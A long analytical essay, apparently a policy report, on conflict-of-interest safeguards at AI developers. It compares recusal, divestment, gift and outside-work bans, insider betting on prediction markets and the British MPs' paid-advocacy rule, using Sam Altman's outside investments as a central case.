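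An official with a large portfolio can put it in a blind trust, in which an independent trustee buys and sells assets without telling her what the trust holds. Because she knows what she put in, federal rules treat her as still having an interest in each original asset until the trustee has sold it or its value has fallen below $1,000. A blind trust does not remove a founder's conflict of interest if it simply keeps the founder's shares.

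If recusal would keep an official out of matters central to her job, her agency can require her to sell the conflicting asset instead. These rules do not bind a developer's staff unless they also work for the government, but companies could sensibly adopt both the test for compulsory sale and the broad definition of participation.

### The corporate rule in Delaware

Delaware law governs a large share of American companies, including OpenAI's main operating company, and it relies on approval more than on recusal. Section 144 of the state's corporation law covers deals between a company and one of its directors or officers, or a business in which that person has an interest. Before 2025, approval by disinterested directors mainly meant that a court would not strike down a deal just because of the conflict, but judges could still examine whether the deal was fair. Since the legislature amended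 the section in March 2025, proper approval protects the director or officer from damages and prevents a court from blocking the deal because of the interest.

Approval by the board or a committee protects the transaction only if the board or committee knows the material facts and a majority of its disinterested directors vote for the transaction in good faith and without gross negligence. These facts expressly include the interested person's part in starting, negotiating or approving the transaction. If most of the board has an interest, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the transaction. An informed vote of the disinterested shareholders also protects it, as does proof that it was fair to the company.

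A director is disinterested if he has no material interest in the deal and no material relationship with anyone who does. He does not lose that status merely because the interested person nominated him. Shareholders argued that the amendments unconstitutionally limited Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes of this kind. The state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* in February 2026.

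A federal official has to stay out of the matter, whereas a chief executive under Delaware law may suggest the deal, negotiate it and even vote on it if the other directors know this and enough of them agree. When a company says an executive was "recused", it may therefore mean much less than a government lawyer would.

### Sam Altman's holdings

Sam Altman is the obvious test of rules on recusal and divestment. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI, which paid him a salary of $66,000 in 2024, but he has invested in hundreds of start-ups, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of April 2026 that Mint republished. Boards of listed companies, by contrast, usually pay executives partly in the company's own shares and bar them from large outside stakes.

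In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and that Sam Altman had invested in. A Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*, gives the values of his stakes, most as of 31 December 2025.

| Company | Business | Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|
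| Helion Energy | Fusion power | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Online forums | Sold by the end of 2025; worth over $600 million on its first day of trading in 2024 |

The other four were the software makers Lattice and Software Applications, the device maker Humane and the drug developer Formation Bio.

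The size of each stake matters more than the number of companies. OpenAI's computing deal with Cerebras is worth $10 billion, but if it doubled Cerebras' value, Altman would gain about $3 million, a trivial sum compared with his fortune, which Forbes puts at $4 billion. Helion makes up roughly two-thirds of the holdings in the table, and it is hard to believe that anyone with that stake could be indifferent to what happens to the company.

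### Helion

Helion is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant and has no revenue yet. Altman testified that he was friends with its founders and first invested in 2015. He put in another $375 million in 2021, his largest investment up to then. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. OpenAI and Helion signed a first agreement on future energy supplies in 2024.

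Mint reports, from unnamed sources, that Altman later asked the Japanese investor SoftBank to join a Helion funding round while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank joined, and its chief executive handled the deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. The account does not show that SoftBank received anything in return, and it may just have liked the investment. But an investor in such a negotiation has good reason to please OpenAI's chief executive. A recusal inside OpenAI would not have covered the request, because OpenAI was not buying Helion's shares.

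Helion had missed its target of generating more electricity than it used by the end of 2024, and it was running short of cash. Altman proposed that OpenAI lead its next funding round with about $500 million, at a price that would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025. If the court document valued his $1.7 billion stake at the January 2025 price, the deal would have raised it to around $11 billion on paper, before allowing for dilution from the new shares.

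OpenAI refused the request. Staff who considered it doubted the technology, and some stayed out of a Slack channel set up for the discussion because they feared their messages might end up in court. OpenAI did agree to a power deal that gives it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, a hundred times the capacity of the plant Helion has agreed to develop for the steelmaker Nucor.

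In March 2026 Altman left Helion's board but kept his shares. He said it was difficult to be on both Helion's board and OpenAI's while the companies explored working together "at significant scale". *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur 2026) reports that Helion raised $465 million in June in a round led by Thrive Capital, which is also a large investor in OpenAI. *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler 2026) describes continuing doubts in September about whether Helion would deliver electricity to Microsoft by 2028, as it has promised.

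The power deal shows that recusal does little about the gain itself. A right to buy electricity may cost OpenAI almost nothing if the plants are never built, but it is valuable to Helion immediately because Helion can show investors that it has a famous customer. According to Mint, Helion did cite the contract while raising money. Altman benefits from that as a shareholder, regardless of who signed the contract.

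Altman's interests also go beyond shares he bought himself. In the summer of 2025 he suggested that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his husband had invested through what is now the couple's family office. In January 2026 OpenAI said it was investing in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman helped to start. A spokesperson said he owned no equity in it, but he sits on its board. Section 208 would treat a federal official in his position as having an interest in Stoke Space through his husband and in Merge Labs through his board seat.

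### Altman's defence

Altman told the court that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their 2024 agreement, and that he did not sign the agreement. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, another republished *Journal* article, reports that Altman also recused himself from the recent talks between the two companies.

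Musk's lawyer pressed Altman hardest on a May 2024 content deal with Reddit, saying that he had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman answered that the board was to approve any final terms and that he had other people in the room. He called this a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

Altman can also argue that these deals benefit OpenAI. The company needs enormous amounts of electricity, so an early claim on a new source could be very valuable if fusion works. His knowledge of young companies may also bring OpenAI opportunities that a chief executive without investments would never hear about. And OpenAI refused when he asked for $500 million, as a company with working safeguards should if the deal was poor. The *Journal* found that OpenAI's leaders and largest investors support him, though some shareholders have privately questioned whether he should lead the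 company after it goes public.

The account of the 2024 Helion agreement is fairly strong, if Altman's recusal was as complete as he says. The account of the Reddit agreement is weaker because, by his own description, he was in the negotiating room, and an official in that position would not count as recused under section 208. Under section 144, his presence would not matter if disinterested directors knew about it, knew about his shares and approved the terms. He may well have followed ordinary corporate practice, but that practice lets a person with an interest in a deal shape it before the board sees it.

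After Altman's return in 2023, OpenAI's new board set up an audit committee to review the conflicts of directors and officers. It never disclosed the details of its strengthened policy, so outsiders cannot check whether Altman followed it. His Helion request broke the policy if interested executives may not propose deals, but he complied if they may propose deals and then recuse themselves. Publishing the policy would show which is true without revealing anything about his private finances.

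### The inquiries and the trial

James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026. Without issuing a subpoena, he asked for a briefing on how OpenAI identifies and prevents conflicts of interest, and for all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and the rules for directors and officers, by 22 May. Comer said he was concerned that executives might use a nonprofit's money to inflate the value of companies they partly own.

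Four days later ten state attorneys general, led by Montana's, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's filings closely before any share offering. According to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, their letter accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" and argued that, because he has no direct equity in OpenAI, his finances have only a limited connection to the company's performance. The states have a direct stake in the question. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) explains that their pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, since many pooled funds would have to hold them. The SEC declined to comment.

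These letters contain accusations and questions, not findings. They rely heavily on the *Journal*'s reporting, and Republicans wrote all of them. Comer had supported Musk's work in government, and Musk owns a competing AI developer. Critics say that Musk and other rivals are trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. The accusations therefore call for caution, but the holdings and the Helion agreements are matters of record.

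No court has decided whether Altman's recusals were adequate, including the one that tried Musk's suit against OpenAI. Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026) notes that Musk's complaint alleged self-dealing over Helion. On 18 May the jury found that he had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on the merits of his main complaint, about OpenAI's change into a for-profit company. The judge accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, according to DW, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

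A stock-market listing would require OpenAI to disclose more detail, because the rules on related-party transactions would apply. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company had filed confidentially for a listing by the end of June. In September, though, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that the offering will wait until 2027.

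### When the recused person runs the company

Much of a chief executive's influence over a decision comes before any vote, in choosing what the company considers, and recusal from the vote doesn't remove it. Without Altman's suggestion in 2022, OpenAI might have looked at Helion anyway, or at a rival fusion company or gas turbines. His recusal in 2024 could not undo any influence the suggestion had. It would be safer to require executives to take such proposals straight to a board committee, which would then have someone else find and price the alternatives.

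The people who decide in the chief executive's place may also depend on him. A manager whose promotion, budget or shares he controls is unlikely to forget which answer he wants, even if he never mentions the subject again. The staff who avoided the Slack channel were worried about litigation, not Altman's displeasure, but the effect was similar, because people with relevant doubts kept them out of the record. OpenAI's refusal of a very large request from its own chief executive is the best evidence that staff can resist this pressure, though refusing may have been easier because the company was telling employees to cut back on side projects at the time.

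Handing the decision to the next most senior person may not remove the conflict. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman has backed and a share of Altman's family fund, according to the House Oversight Committee's letter. Mathur also lists him among Helion's backers, so he too would need to step aside from a Helion decision.

That leaves the board. Fan and Nguyen recount that the employees who threatened to leave in November 2023 asked for Bret Taylor as a new director, and that he became chairman in the agreement that brought Altman back. This does not make Taylor partial, and it would not disqualify him under section 144. But every director knows that the board that dismissed Altman, partly because it knew too little about his investments, had to reinstate him within a week. A director who thinks a recusal is a sham has to decide whether to risk a similar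 defeat by challenging it.

Recusal is harder for someone with many investments. Altman has interests in energy, chips, payments, devices and medicine, and a decision can affect Helion without involving a contract with it. If a competing power company offers OpenAI cheap electricity, accepting could reduce what OpenAI later buys from Helion. A recusal list should therefore include the competitors of each company he owns, and for someone with hundreds of investments it soon covers much of the job. At that stage the federal test would favour selling the most important stakes, since a chief executive who cannot discuss electricity or computing misses decisions that are very important to an AI developer.

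Recusal is weak protection when the person with the conflict sets the agenda and controls the careers of the people who decide. It can still help if the board's committee gets proposals directly, hires its own advisers and hears staff without the chief executive present. Recusal then removes at least the open pressure, and a court can later examine the committee's minutes.

### Why it is easier for an engineer

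Suppose a mid-level engineer at the same company owns $20,000 of shares in a firm that sells monitoring software, and her team needs to buy some. She tells her manager, who asks an engineer on another team to compare the products. She doesn't write the requirements, score the bids or see the competitors' prices. The substitute reports to the manager and has nothing to gain from pleasing the engineer who owns the shares. The arrangement takes perhaps two days of somebody's time.

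Recusal is normally enough for a person who has one interest that affects one purchase and who appoints nobody, if her manager writes down who replaced her and when she can return. If nobody else understands the software being bought, the manager can let her answer factual questions in writing while someone else makes the comparison, or can pay an outside expert.

If she moved to a job in which she evaluated monitoring software every week, she would have to recuse herself from most of her work. She should either sell the shares or stay in her current job.

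### What a forced sale costs

Shares that trade on an exchange are easy to sell. Altman could sell his Reddit shares after the company went public, and the engineer could sell a listed holding in minutes. Shares in private companies are much harder to sell. The company often has a right to buy them first or to refuse the buyer, and the few people willing to buy may demand a steep discount. Some employees and advisers hold options they cannot transfer. A sale can also hurt the start-up, since other investors may wonder why a well-informed backer wants to sell.

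A rule that forces a sale within 90 days makes the owner accept the price available at the time, and bad timing can cost the owner more than the discount. If Altman had sold his Helion stake at the January 2025 price, he would have received about $1.7 billion, on the same assumption about the court document as before. At the June 2026 valuation, the stake would have been worth close to $5 billion. The price could as easily have fallen, since Helion had missed one deadline and investors were worried about the next.

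Divesting can also trigger tax on the gains. The top federal rate on long-term gains is 23.8%, including a surtax on investment income, and California adds up to 13.3%. If the $375 million Altman invested in 2021 were all he had ever paid for a $1.7 billion stake, a California resident selling it at those rates would owe about $490 million. A later sale would be taxed too, so divesting would only make him pay sooner, unless he had planned to give the shares away or hold them until he died. Investors in small start-ups can also lose a federal tax exemption if they sell before holding the shares for five years. Federal officials, unlike company employees, can postpone the tax if the government certifies that they had to sell and they move the money into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days.

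According to Mint, Altman has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a line of credit with JPMorgan, which he uses to make other investments. Selling the shares could oblige him to repay part of the loan or offer the bank other collateral. A sale could also create a new conflict if a supplier or investor that wants something from OpenAI bought the shares at a generous price. An independent valuation and a list of barred buyers would reduce that risk, but they would also shrink an already small market.

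These costs justify a long deadline, or a sale in stages. They are a weaker argument for letting a chief executive keep a stake of this size while his company deals with the start-up, because OpenAI could instead decline to do business with Helion for as long as Altman owns the shares. OpenAI would give up its claim on electricity that Helion has not yet shown it can generate, and Altman would have to choose between keeping his shares and letting the two companies do business.

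## Bans on gifts, outside work and outside holdings

A flat ban bars everyone it covers from accepting a certain kind of payment, doing a certain kind of work or owning a certain kind of share, whether or not it would affect their judgement. If an AI developer banned shares in its suppliers, the engineer with $20,000 of shares in a monitoring-software firm would have to sell them, and her manager would not need to find a substitute for her.

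The case for such bans rests on four claims: payments influence judgement even when nothing is agreed in return, people do not notice this influence on themselves, employers who review payments case by case miss too many of them, and staff and employers can bear the burdens of a ban.

### Do small payments sway judgement?

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. DeJong and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsored meals and physician prescribing*, linked payment records for 279,669 American doctors with their prescriptions under Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older people. They looked at 63,524 payments related to four brand-name drugs. Meals made up 95% of these payments and cost less than $20 on average. For each drug, the researchers compared doctors who had received one meal promoting it with doctors who had received none.

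| Promoted drug | Compared with | Odds ratio for one meal |
|---|---|---|
| Desvenlafaxine (depression) | Other SSRIs and SNRIs | 2.18 |
| Nebivolol (blood pressure) | Other beta-blockers | 1.70 |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure) | Other ACE inhibitors and ARBs | 1.52 |
| Rosuvastatin (cholesterol) | Other statins | 1.18 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If doctors who received no meal chose the promoted drug for 5 patients in 100, a ratio of 2.18 would correspond to about 10 in 100, and a ratio of 1.18 to about 6. Doctors who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drugs at even higher rates.

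These figures show an association, as the researchers say, but cannot show that the meals caused the prescriptions. Sales representatives may take lunch to doctors who already like the drug. The payment records ran from August to December 2013 and the prescriptions covered the whole year, so some of the prescriptions came before the meal. A representative who brings lunch also makes a sales pitch, and the pitch alone could change a doctor's mind.

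A later study, *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin*, matched 102,590 doctors on their characteristics and compared payments in 2016 with prescriptions in 2017. Doctors who had received payments had about 58 more insulin claims in 2017 than those who had not. But the gap had grown by only 2.4 claims since 2016, so nearly all of it already existed in the year of the payments. Earlier payments may have created the gap, or the companies may have paid doctors who were already prescribing a lot of insulin.

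*Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* concedes that companies may choose their targets this way, and argues that even then the gifts would help to maintain prescribing habits that suit the industry. That is plausible, but weaker than the claim that gifts change what doctors do.

Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), in *You Owe Me*, ran an experiment, which can separate cause from selection. People chose between two producers' products for somebody else, and a producer could give the chooser a small gift. The gift carried no information about the product and no promise of later payment, but choosers still responded strongly to it, at the expense of the person they were choosing for. The earlier working paper (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012) adds that choosers reacted strongly against a producer who could have given a gift but didn't.

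The first claim is fairly well supported. The experiment shows that small gifts can bias a choice, and the medical data are at least consistent with the same bias in professional work. Neither indicates how large the effect would be on an engineer comparing cloud suppliers.

### Do people notice?

Doctors tend to deny that payments influence them. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, a review of earlier research, describes doctors who roughly tripled their prescribing of two of a company's drugs after attending its symposium with all expenses paid. They insisted that the trip had made no difference. But the same review found no significant link between industry-paid lunches and doctors' requests for their hospitals to stock the company's drug.

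Participants in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment understood what the giver wanted and favoured the giver anyway. The researchers think a gift creates an obligation to reciprocate, which people can feel even when they know why the gift was given. A training course that explained vendors' motives to engineers might therefore achieve little.

So the claim that people do not notice the influence is only partly right. But the argument for a ban requires only that people cannot reliably correct for the influence, whether because they are unaware of it or because they feel bound by it.

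In the experiment, disclosing the gift or limiting its size did not reduce its effect. Klaus Schmidt told the American Economic Association that in certain domains "we should indeed abolish" gifts. A ban on all gifts from suppliers should also remove the resentment towards a supplier who brings nothing, because nobody would expect a gift.

### Does case-by-case review miss payments?

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, used to let its scientists consult for drug companies with the agency's approval. In 2003 it emerged that senior officials had received large consulting fees and share options. A congressional subcommittee then asked 20 drug companies for their agreements with NIH staff. The companies reported 264, and California Healthline's *Proposed Revisions to NIH Oversight of Consulting Agreements Inadequate* says agency officials allegedly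 did not know about roughly 100 of them.

If those numbers were right, more than a third of the agreements had escaped review. But an NIH review found that an earlier internal investigation had wrongly implicated more than half of about 100 scientists, and possibly as many as 80%, according to California Healthline's *NIH Improperly Implicated Many Scientists for Alleged Conflicts of Interests*. By then the agency's director, Elias Zerhouni, had announced severe new restrictions.

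Reviewers can also approve a payment they should have refused, and a ban prevents that mistake. A ban does less to stop undisclosed payments, because a scientist who hides a contract from a reviewer could also hide it under a ban. But a ban makes the breach obvious to anyone who sees the contract, including the company that wrote it. Under case-by-case review, a colleague who hears about the consulting may assume that somebody approved it.

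### What the NIH ban did

On 1 February 2005 Zerhouni prohibited NIH scientists from consulting for drug, biotechnology and medical device companies. *NIH consulting ban a matter of ethics* (Bloom, 2005) lists the other limits: no consulting for research institutes that the NIH funds, no more than $15,000 in drug and biotechnology shares, and no more than $200 from prizes and honoraria.

At least 1,300 employees sent in comments, and Zerhouni admitted that the rules might have been calibrated "a little too stringently." The final rules, issued in August 2005, eased the restrictions on shares. The agency would limit junior officials' holdings only case by case, where circumstances called for it. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that the agency kept the consulting ban, although many employees had asked for a looser one. Applied Clinical Trials reports that Zerhouni kept the ban because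 the agency needed to restore public trust and had no way to prevent abuses.

About 70% of 900 NIH research faculty answered a survey conducted between October 2008 and January 2009. The share who said they consulted for industry fell from 33.1% before the rules to 7.8% afterwards, and the share who said they sat on companies' scientific advisory boards fell from 31.5% to 16.0%. Some of the remaining work may have been legitimate, because the rules allowed exceptions with extra oversight. The answers were self-reported, so some respondents may also have left out work the rules now forbade.

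The researchers published about as much after the ban as before it (5.26 articles each per year, compared with 5.29), and the rules had little effect on their professional work outside industry. But 80% of them thought the rules were too restrictive and 77% thought they hindered the agency's mission, while 45% thought they had helped public trust.

There is less evidence on recruitment. In 2006 NIH had an outside firm survey its employees about the likely effects of its ethics rules (NIH 2006). The Scientist's *Ethics rules may hurt NIH staffing* reports that 73% of the 8,000 employees surveyed expected the rules to improve the agency's credibility with the public, while over half expected them to harm recruitment and retention. But more than three-quarters expected the rules to have no effect or a good effect on their own careers. Ezekiel Emanuel, an NIH bioethicist, said the consulting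 ban went "way beyond" preventing conflicts of interest.

The NIH experience shows that an employer can end most outside consulting and still have a productive research staff. It does not show whether decisions became less biased or how many people left, and a survey of staff still at the agency in 2008 could not reach those who had gone. AI developers pay far more than the government, so few of their engineers need consulting income, which should make this easier for them. But an unhappy engineer can join a competitor within weeks, which may make it harder.

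### Salary supplements and brokers' gifts

Section 209 of the US criminal code bars anyone except the government from paying an executive-branch employee for doing her government job, and bars her from accepting such pay. Prosecutors don't have to show that the payer wanted a favour or that any decision changed. The section does not prohibit pay for unrelated outside work, so disputes usually concern what a payment was for.

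Section 209 has wide exceptions. It does not apply to officials who work without government pay, or to "special government employees", temporary staff such as outside experts whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days a year. An official can also stay in a former employer's pension plan. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), Boeing had made payments to five employees who were leaving for lower-paid federal posts. The Supreme Court held that the section did not cover money paid before the recipients became officials.

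A developer could copy the basic rule by forbidding outsiders to top up its employees' pay. That would stop a campaign group from giving a safety researcher a monthly stipend so that he can afford to stay at the company, even if the group asked him for nothing in return. *Crandon* points to a gap the developer would need to close. If a cloud company gives a salesman an unusually generous leaving bonus just before he joins the developer's purchasing team, he arrives grateful to a supplier. The developer should ask new staff about such payments. Nobody knows how many payments section 209 has prevented, because payments that are never offered leave no record.

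Brokerage rules limit gifts rather than banning them. Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-05* (2026), a brokerage firm and its staff may give an employee of a client, vendor or other business contact no more than $300 a year in connection with the business of the recipient's employer. The $300 limit took effect on 30 March 2026. According to the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), the limit had been $100 since 1992 and $50 before that. Lower limits still apply under other rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *FINRA Raises Gifts Rule Limit to $300* (2026).

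Some of the details are worth copying. A firm must add up gifts from all its staff to the same person, so five salesmen cannot each give $300. It must value a sports ticket at its cost or its face value, whichever is higher. The person giving a gift cannot decide whether it relates to business.

The exceptions are much more generous than the $300 limit itself. Skadden's *Raising the Limit* (2026) confirms that the limit does not cover ordinary business entertainment if someone from the brokerage firm is present. The host's presence makes the evening look like business, but it probably also strengthens the guest's sense of obligation. Michael Kail became an adviser to Platfora, one of the vendors in the Netflix case, after drinks with its chief executive.

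FINRA set its $300 gift limit by allowing for inflation, including about ten years of future inflation, rather than by measuring how large a gift must be to influence people. The limit would let a supplier give an engineer the equivalent of fifteen of the meals in DeJong and colleagues' study. A developer would do better to forbid staff who choose suppliers from accepting any gifts or entertainment from bidders. Open Philanthropy's rule is workable for everyone else. Under it, staff refuse gifts from grantees and contractors where that is socially acceptable, and disclose any worth more than $50 that are awkward to refuse.

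### What an AI developer could ban

A developer can fairly ask staff not to buy shares in its suppliers and rivals. The ban should exempt diversified funds, as Open Philanthropy's investment policy does, because most funds that track the American stock market own Nvidia and Alphabet. Some new staff also arrive with shares from their last job, including shares in unlisted start-ups. The simplest solution is to forbid new purchases, set a deadline for selling listed shares, and have staff recuse themselves from decisions involving companies whose shares they cannot sell.

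Angel investing, in which individuals put their own money into young companies, is harder to regulate because the conflict often arises after the investment is made. An engineer might invest $25,000 in a friend's medical software start-up that, two years later, is selling data-labelling tools to her employer. Banning all such investments would stop many harmless ones, and California limits employers' control over lawful conduct outside work. A narrower ban could cover companies that sell to the developer, compete with it or are trying to become suppliers. People who approve purchases could reasonably face a wider ban covering any young company that sells to businesses, since Kail's vendors were mostly such companies.

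The developer should consider who is paying for a talk. If a chip maker offers a researcher $10,000 to speak at its sales conference, she can give the talk without the fee, and her employer can buy the plane ticket. Open Philanthropy sometimes asks staff to let it cover their expenses when an event's organiser offers to pay them. A university's $500 honorarium raises little concern unless the university wants something from the developer. The NIH's $200 limit on honoraria treated the two payers alike, which is simple to enforce but needlessly blocks payments that raise little concern.

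No staff should be allowed to take second jobs with rivals or suppliers. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, was discussing a senior post at another AI company while copying Google's files, and no reviewer could sensibly have approved that post while he kept his access. Teaching, writing and unpaid work for professional bodies can continue, as they did at the NIH. Prior approval is enough for other paid work. Open Philanthropy requires it for every outside payment, including market-rate fees that the employee thinks are unrelated to her job.

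### Betting and trading on inside knowledge

Prediction markets are websites where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as the release of a new model by a certain date. Betting on one gives an insider a private interest in her employer's decisions, even though nobody is paying her for a favour. A safety reviewer who has bet $20,000 on a release before 30 June has a reason to approve the model by then.

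In February 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* both rely on the same Wired article, so they are not independent. According to these reports, the dismissal followed an internal investigation, and Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff about it in a memo. An OpenAI spokesperson said that company policy forbids such use of confidential information. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the bets, and neither report includes the employee's side.

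Tech Times also describes an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts betting on OpenAI events. Thirteen new accounts had staked more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser. This pattern does not show who held the accounts, who could be employees, friends of employees, staff at a partner company or strangers copying a large bet. Nothing published connects them with the person OpenAI dismissed.

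In May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with using unpublished data on the year's most popular searches to win more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, a prediction market. WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that he allegedly changed his bets as the internal data changed. Google placed him on leave and called the alleged bets a serious breach of its policies. The data had been in a tool open to all employees, according to Google, so a betting rule limited to senior staff would not have covered him. In July his lawyers told the judge that they were considering several defences, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*.

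The law on such bets is unsettled. One type of federal fraud charge requires the contract to be a "swap", meaning that the event must be associated with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (The Block, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled, at an early stage of a different dispute, that sports contracts do not meet this test. In a case against a soldier accused of betting on American action in Venezuela, another New York judge left the question for trial, according to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026). A bet on the release date of an AI model looks more commercial than a bet on a football match, but it is unclear whether a bet on the year's most-searched celebrity would qualify. A wire fraud charge does not require a swap, and the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter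 v. United States* (1987) that a company's confidential business information is property under the wire fraud statute.

The law is clearer on share trading. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) that someone who secretly uses an employer's confidential information to trade listed shares can commit securities fraud even if the shares are in another company. An engineer who learns of a huge chip order and buys the chip maker's shares could therefore be guilty.

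A developer can forbid staff to bet on anything concerning the company, its suppliers or its rivals, regardless of what they know, without waiting for the courts to define a swap. The company then needs to prove only that an employee placed the bet, not how she got her information. Such a ban barely burdens staff, because nobody's career depends on betting on things like launch dates.

### Does high pay make small payments harmless?

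Suppose an engineer owns $4 million of shares in a developer worth $1 trillion, and a software supplier offers her $5,000 for a day's consulting. The fee is 0.125% of the value of her shares, so it seems absurd that she would risk her employer's interests for it.

The comparison is misleading, because her choice barely affects the value of her shares. She owns 0.0004% of the company. If she picks the supplier and the developer wastes $10 million as a result, her shares lose about $40, assuming that the company's value falls by the full $10 million. The fee is 125 times that, so the mistake would have to cost the developer $1.25 billion before she lost as much as the supplier paid her. At a start-up worth $10 billion, the same $10 million mistake would reduce the value of a $4 million stake by $4,000, so she would have more reason to choose carefully.

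Her pay does give her a strong reason not to take the money secretly. If she would lose $2 million in unvested shares on dismissal, a 1-in-400 chance of discovery means an expected loss of $5,000, as much as the fee itself. But this works only if the employer forbids the fee. If the employer allows consulting for suppliers, she can take the money without risking anything. High pay therefore makes a ban easier to obey and enforce, but it does not make the payment harmless.

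Evidence on gifts also suggests that high pay may not protect people from outside influence. Doctors who accept $20 lunches prescribe more of the promoted drugs, even though $20 is only 0.008% of a $250,000 income. If Malmendier and Schmidt are right that gifts work by creating a sense of obligation, the recipient's wealth may not matter much. Their working paper did find that financial incentives weakened the effect of a gift, so equity may offer some protection, but a $40 incentive to avoid a $10 million mistake is unlikely to achieve much.

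The meal study shows only a correlation, and nobody in the experiment was a millionaire. A very rich engineer might forget the $5,000 within a week. But she would also hardly miss it if her employer told her to turn it down, and the developer would lose only whatever she might have learned from a day with the supplier.

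## Bans on paid advocacy

Paid advocacy means arguing for a decision that would benefit someone who pays the person arguing. A developer can let its staff keep some outside income but ban them from paid advocacy at work.

Suppose a cloud company pays an engineer at an AI developer $2,000 a month to train its staff at weekends. If she tells her colleagues at the developer that the cloud company deserves a contract, that is paid advocacy, even if she believes it and nobody asked her to say it. It would be bribery if the company paid her in return for steering the contract its way. Paid advocacy requires no such exchange, so the employer does not have to prove one. If she has nothing to do with the developer's dealings with the cloud company, she just has a second job. If she leaves the developer, joins the cloud company's sales team and comes back to pitch for the contract, she is lobbying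 openly on behalf of a known client.

### The House of Commons rule

The best-developed ban applies to British MPs. The House of Commons' *The Code of Conduct together with the Guide to the Rules* (2023) bars an MP from starting or taking part in a parliamentary proceeding that would give a financial or material benefit to a person or organisation that pays the MP or a member of the MP's family. Proceedings include speeches, written questions, amendments to bills and questions to committee witnesses. The same restriction applies to approaches to ministers, other MPs and officials, and it covers sitting in on a payer's meeting with a minister.

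A payment restricts an MP for 12 months after the MP receives it. A future payment also restricts an MP who has a "firm and specific expectation" of receiving it within six months. An MP who wants to speak sooner can repay everything the payer has given in the past 12 months.

The rule does not stop MPs from having outside jobs. It does not apply if the benefit is spread very widely, for example across a whole industry, so an MP who consults for one drug company may still argue for a tax break for all drug companies. MPs can take up a constituent's problem with a minister even if the constituent pays them, provided they declare the payment. An MP who is an unpaid member of a charity or trade association can support its campaigns, but a paid adviser cannot argue for its benefit.

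UK Parliament's *Code of conduct and rules of the House* summarises several of the changes made in 2023.

| | Before | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted conduct | A stricter test for MPs who started a proceeding or approach than for those who joined in | The same test for both |
| How long a payment counts | Six months | 12 months |
| Exception for reporting a serious wrong | The MP could approach officials "with evidence" of it | The MP must say from the outset that this is the purpose, and may only supply the evidence, once |
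| Outside jobs | No compulsory clause against lobbying | A written contract must rule out lobbying for the employer |

The reforms also protect MPs who ask the Registrar of Members' Financial Interests for advice and follow it. The aim was to encourage MPs to ask before acting, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee announce proposed package of reforms to tighten lobbying rules*. Daniel Greenberg, the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards, investigates breaches. His *Template Provision on Lobbying for Reward* (2023) advises on wording that MPs and their outside employers could use in the new contracts.

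MPs may not sell advice on how to influence Parliament either. In October 2024 the House removed two exceptions to that ban, for advice on public policy and for general advice about how Parliament works. An AI developer has the same problem if a supplier pays one of its managers for coaching on how the company chooses suppliers, because the supplier gains from her position even though she never argues on its behalf.

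### Owen Paterson

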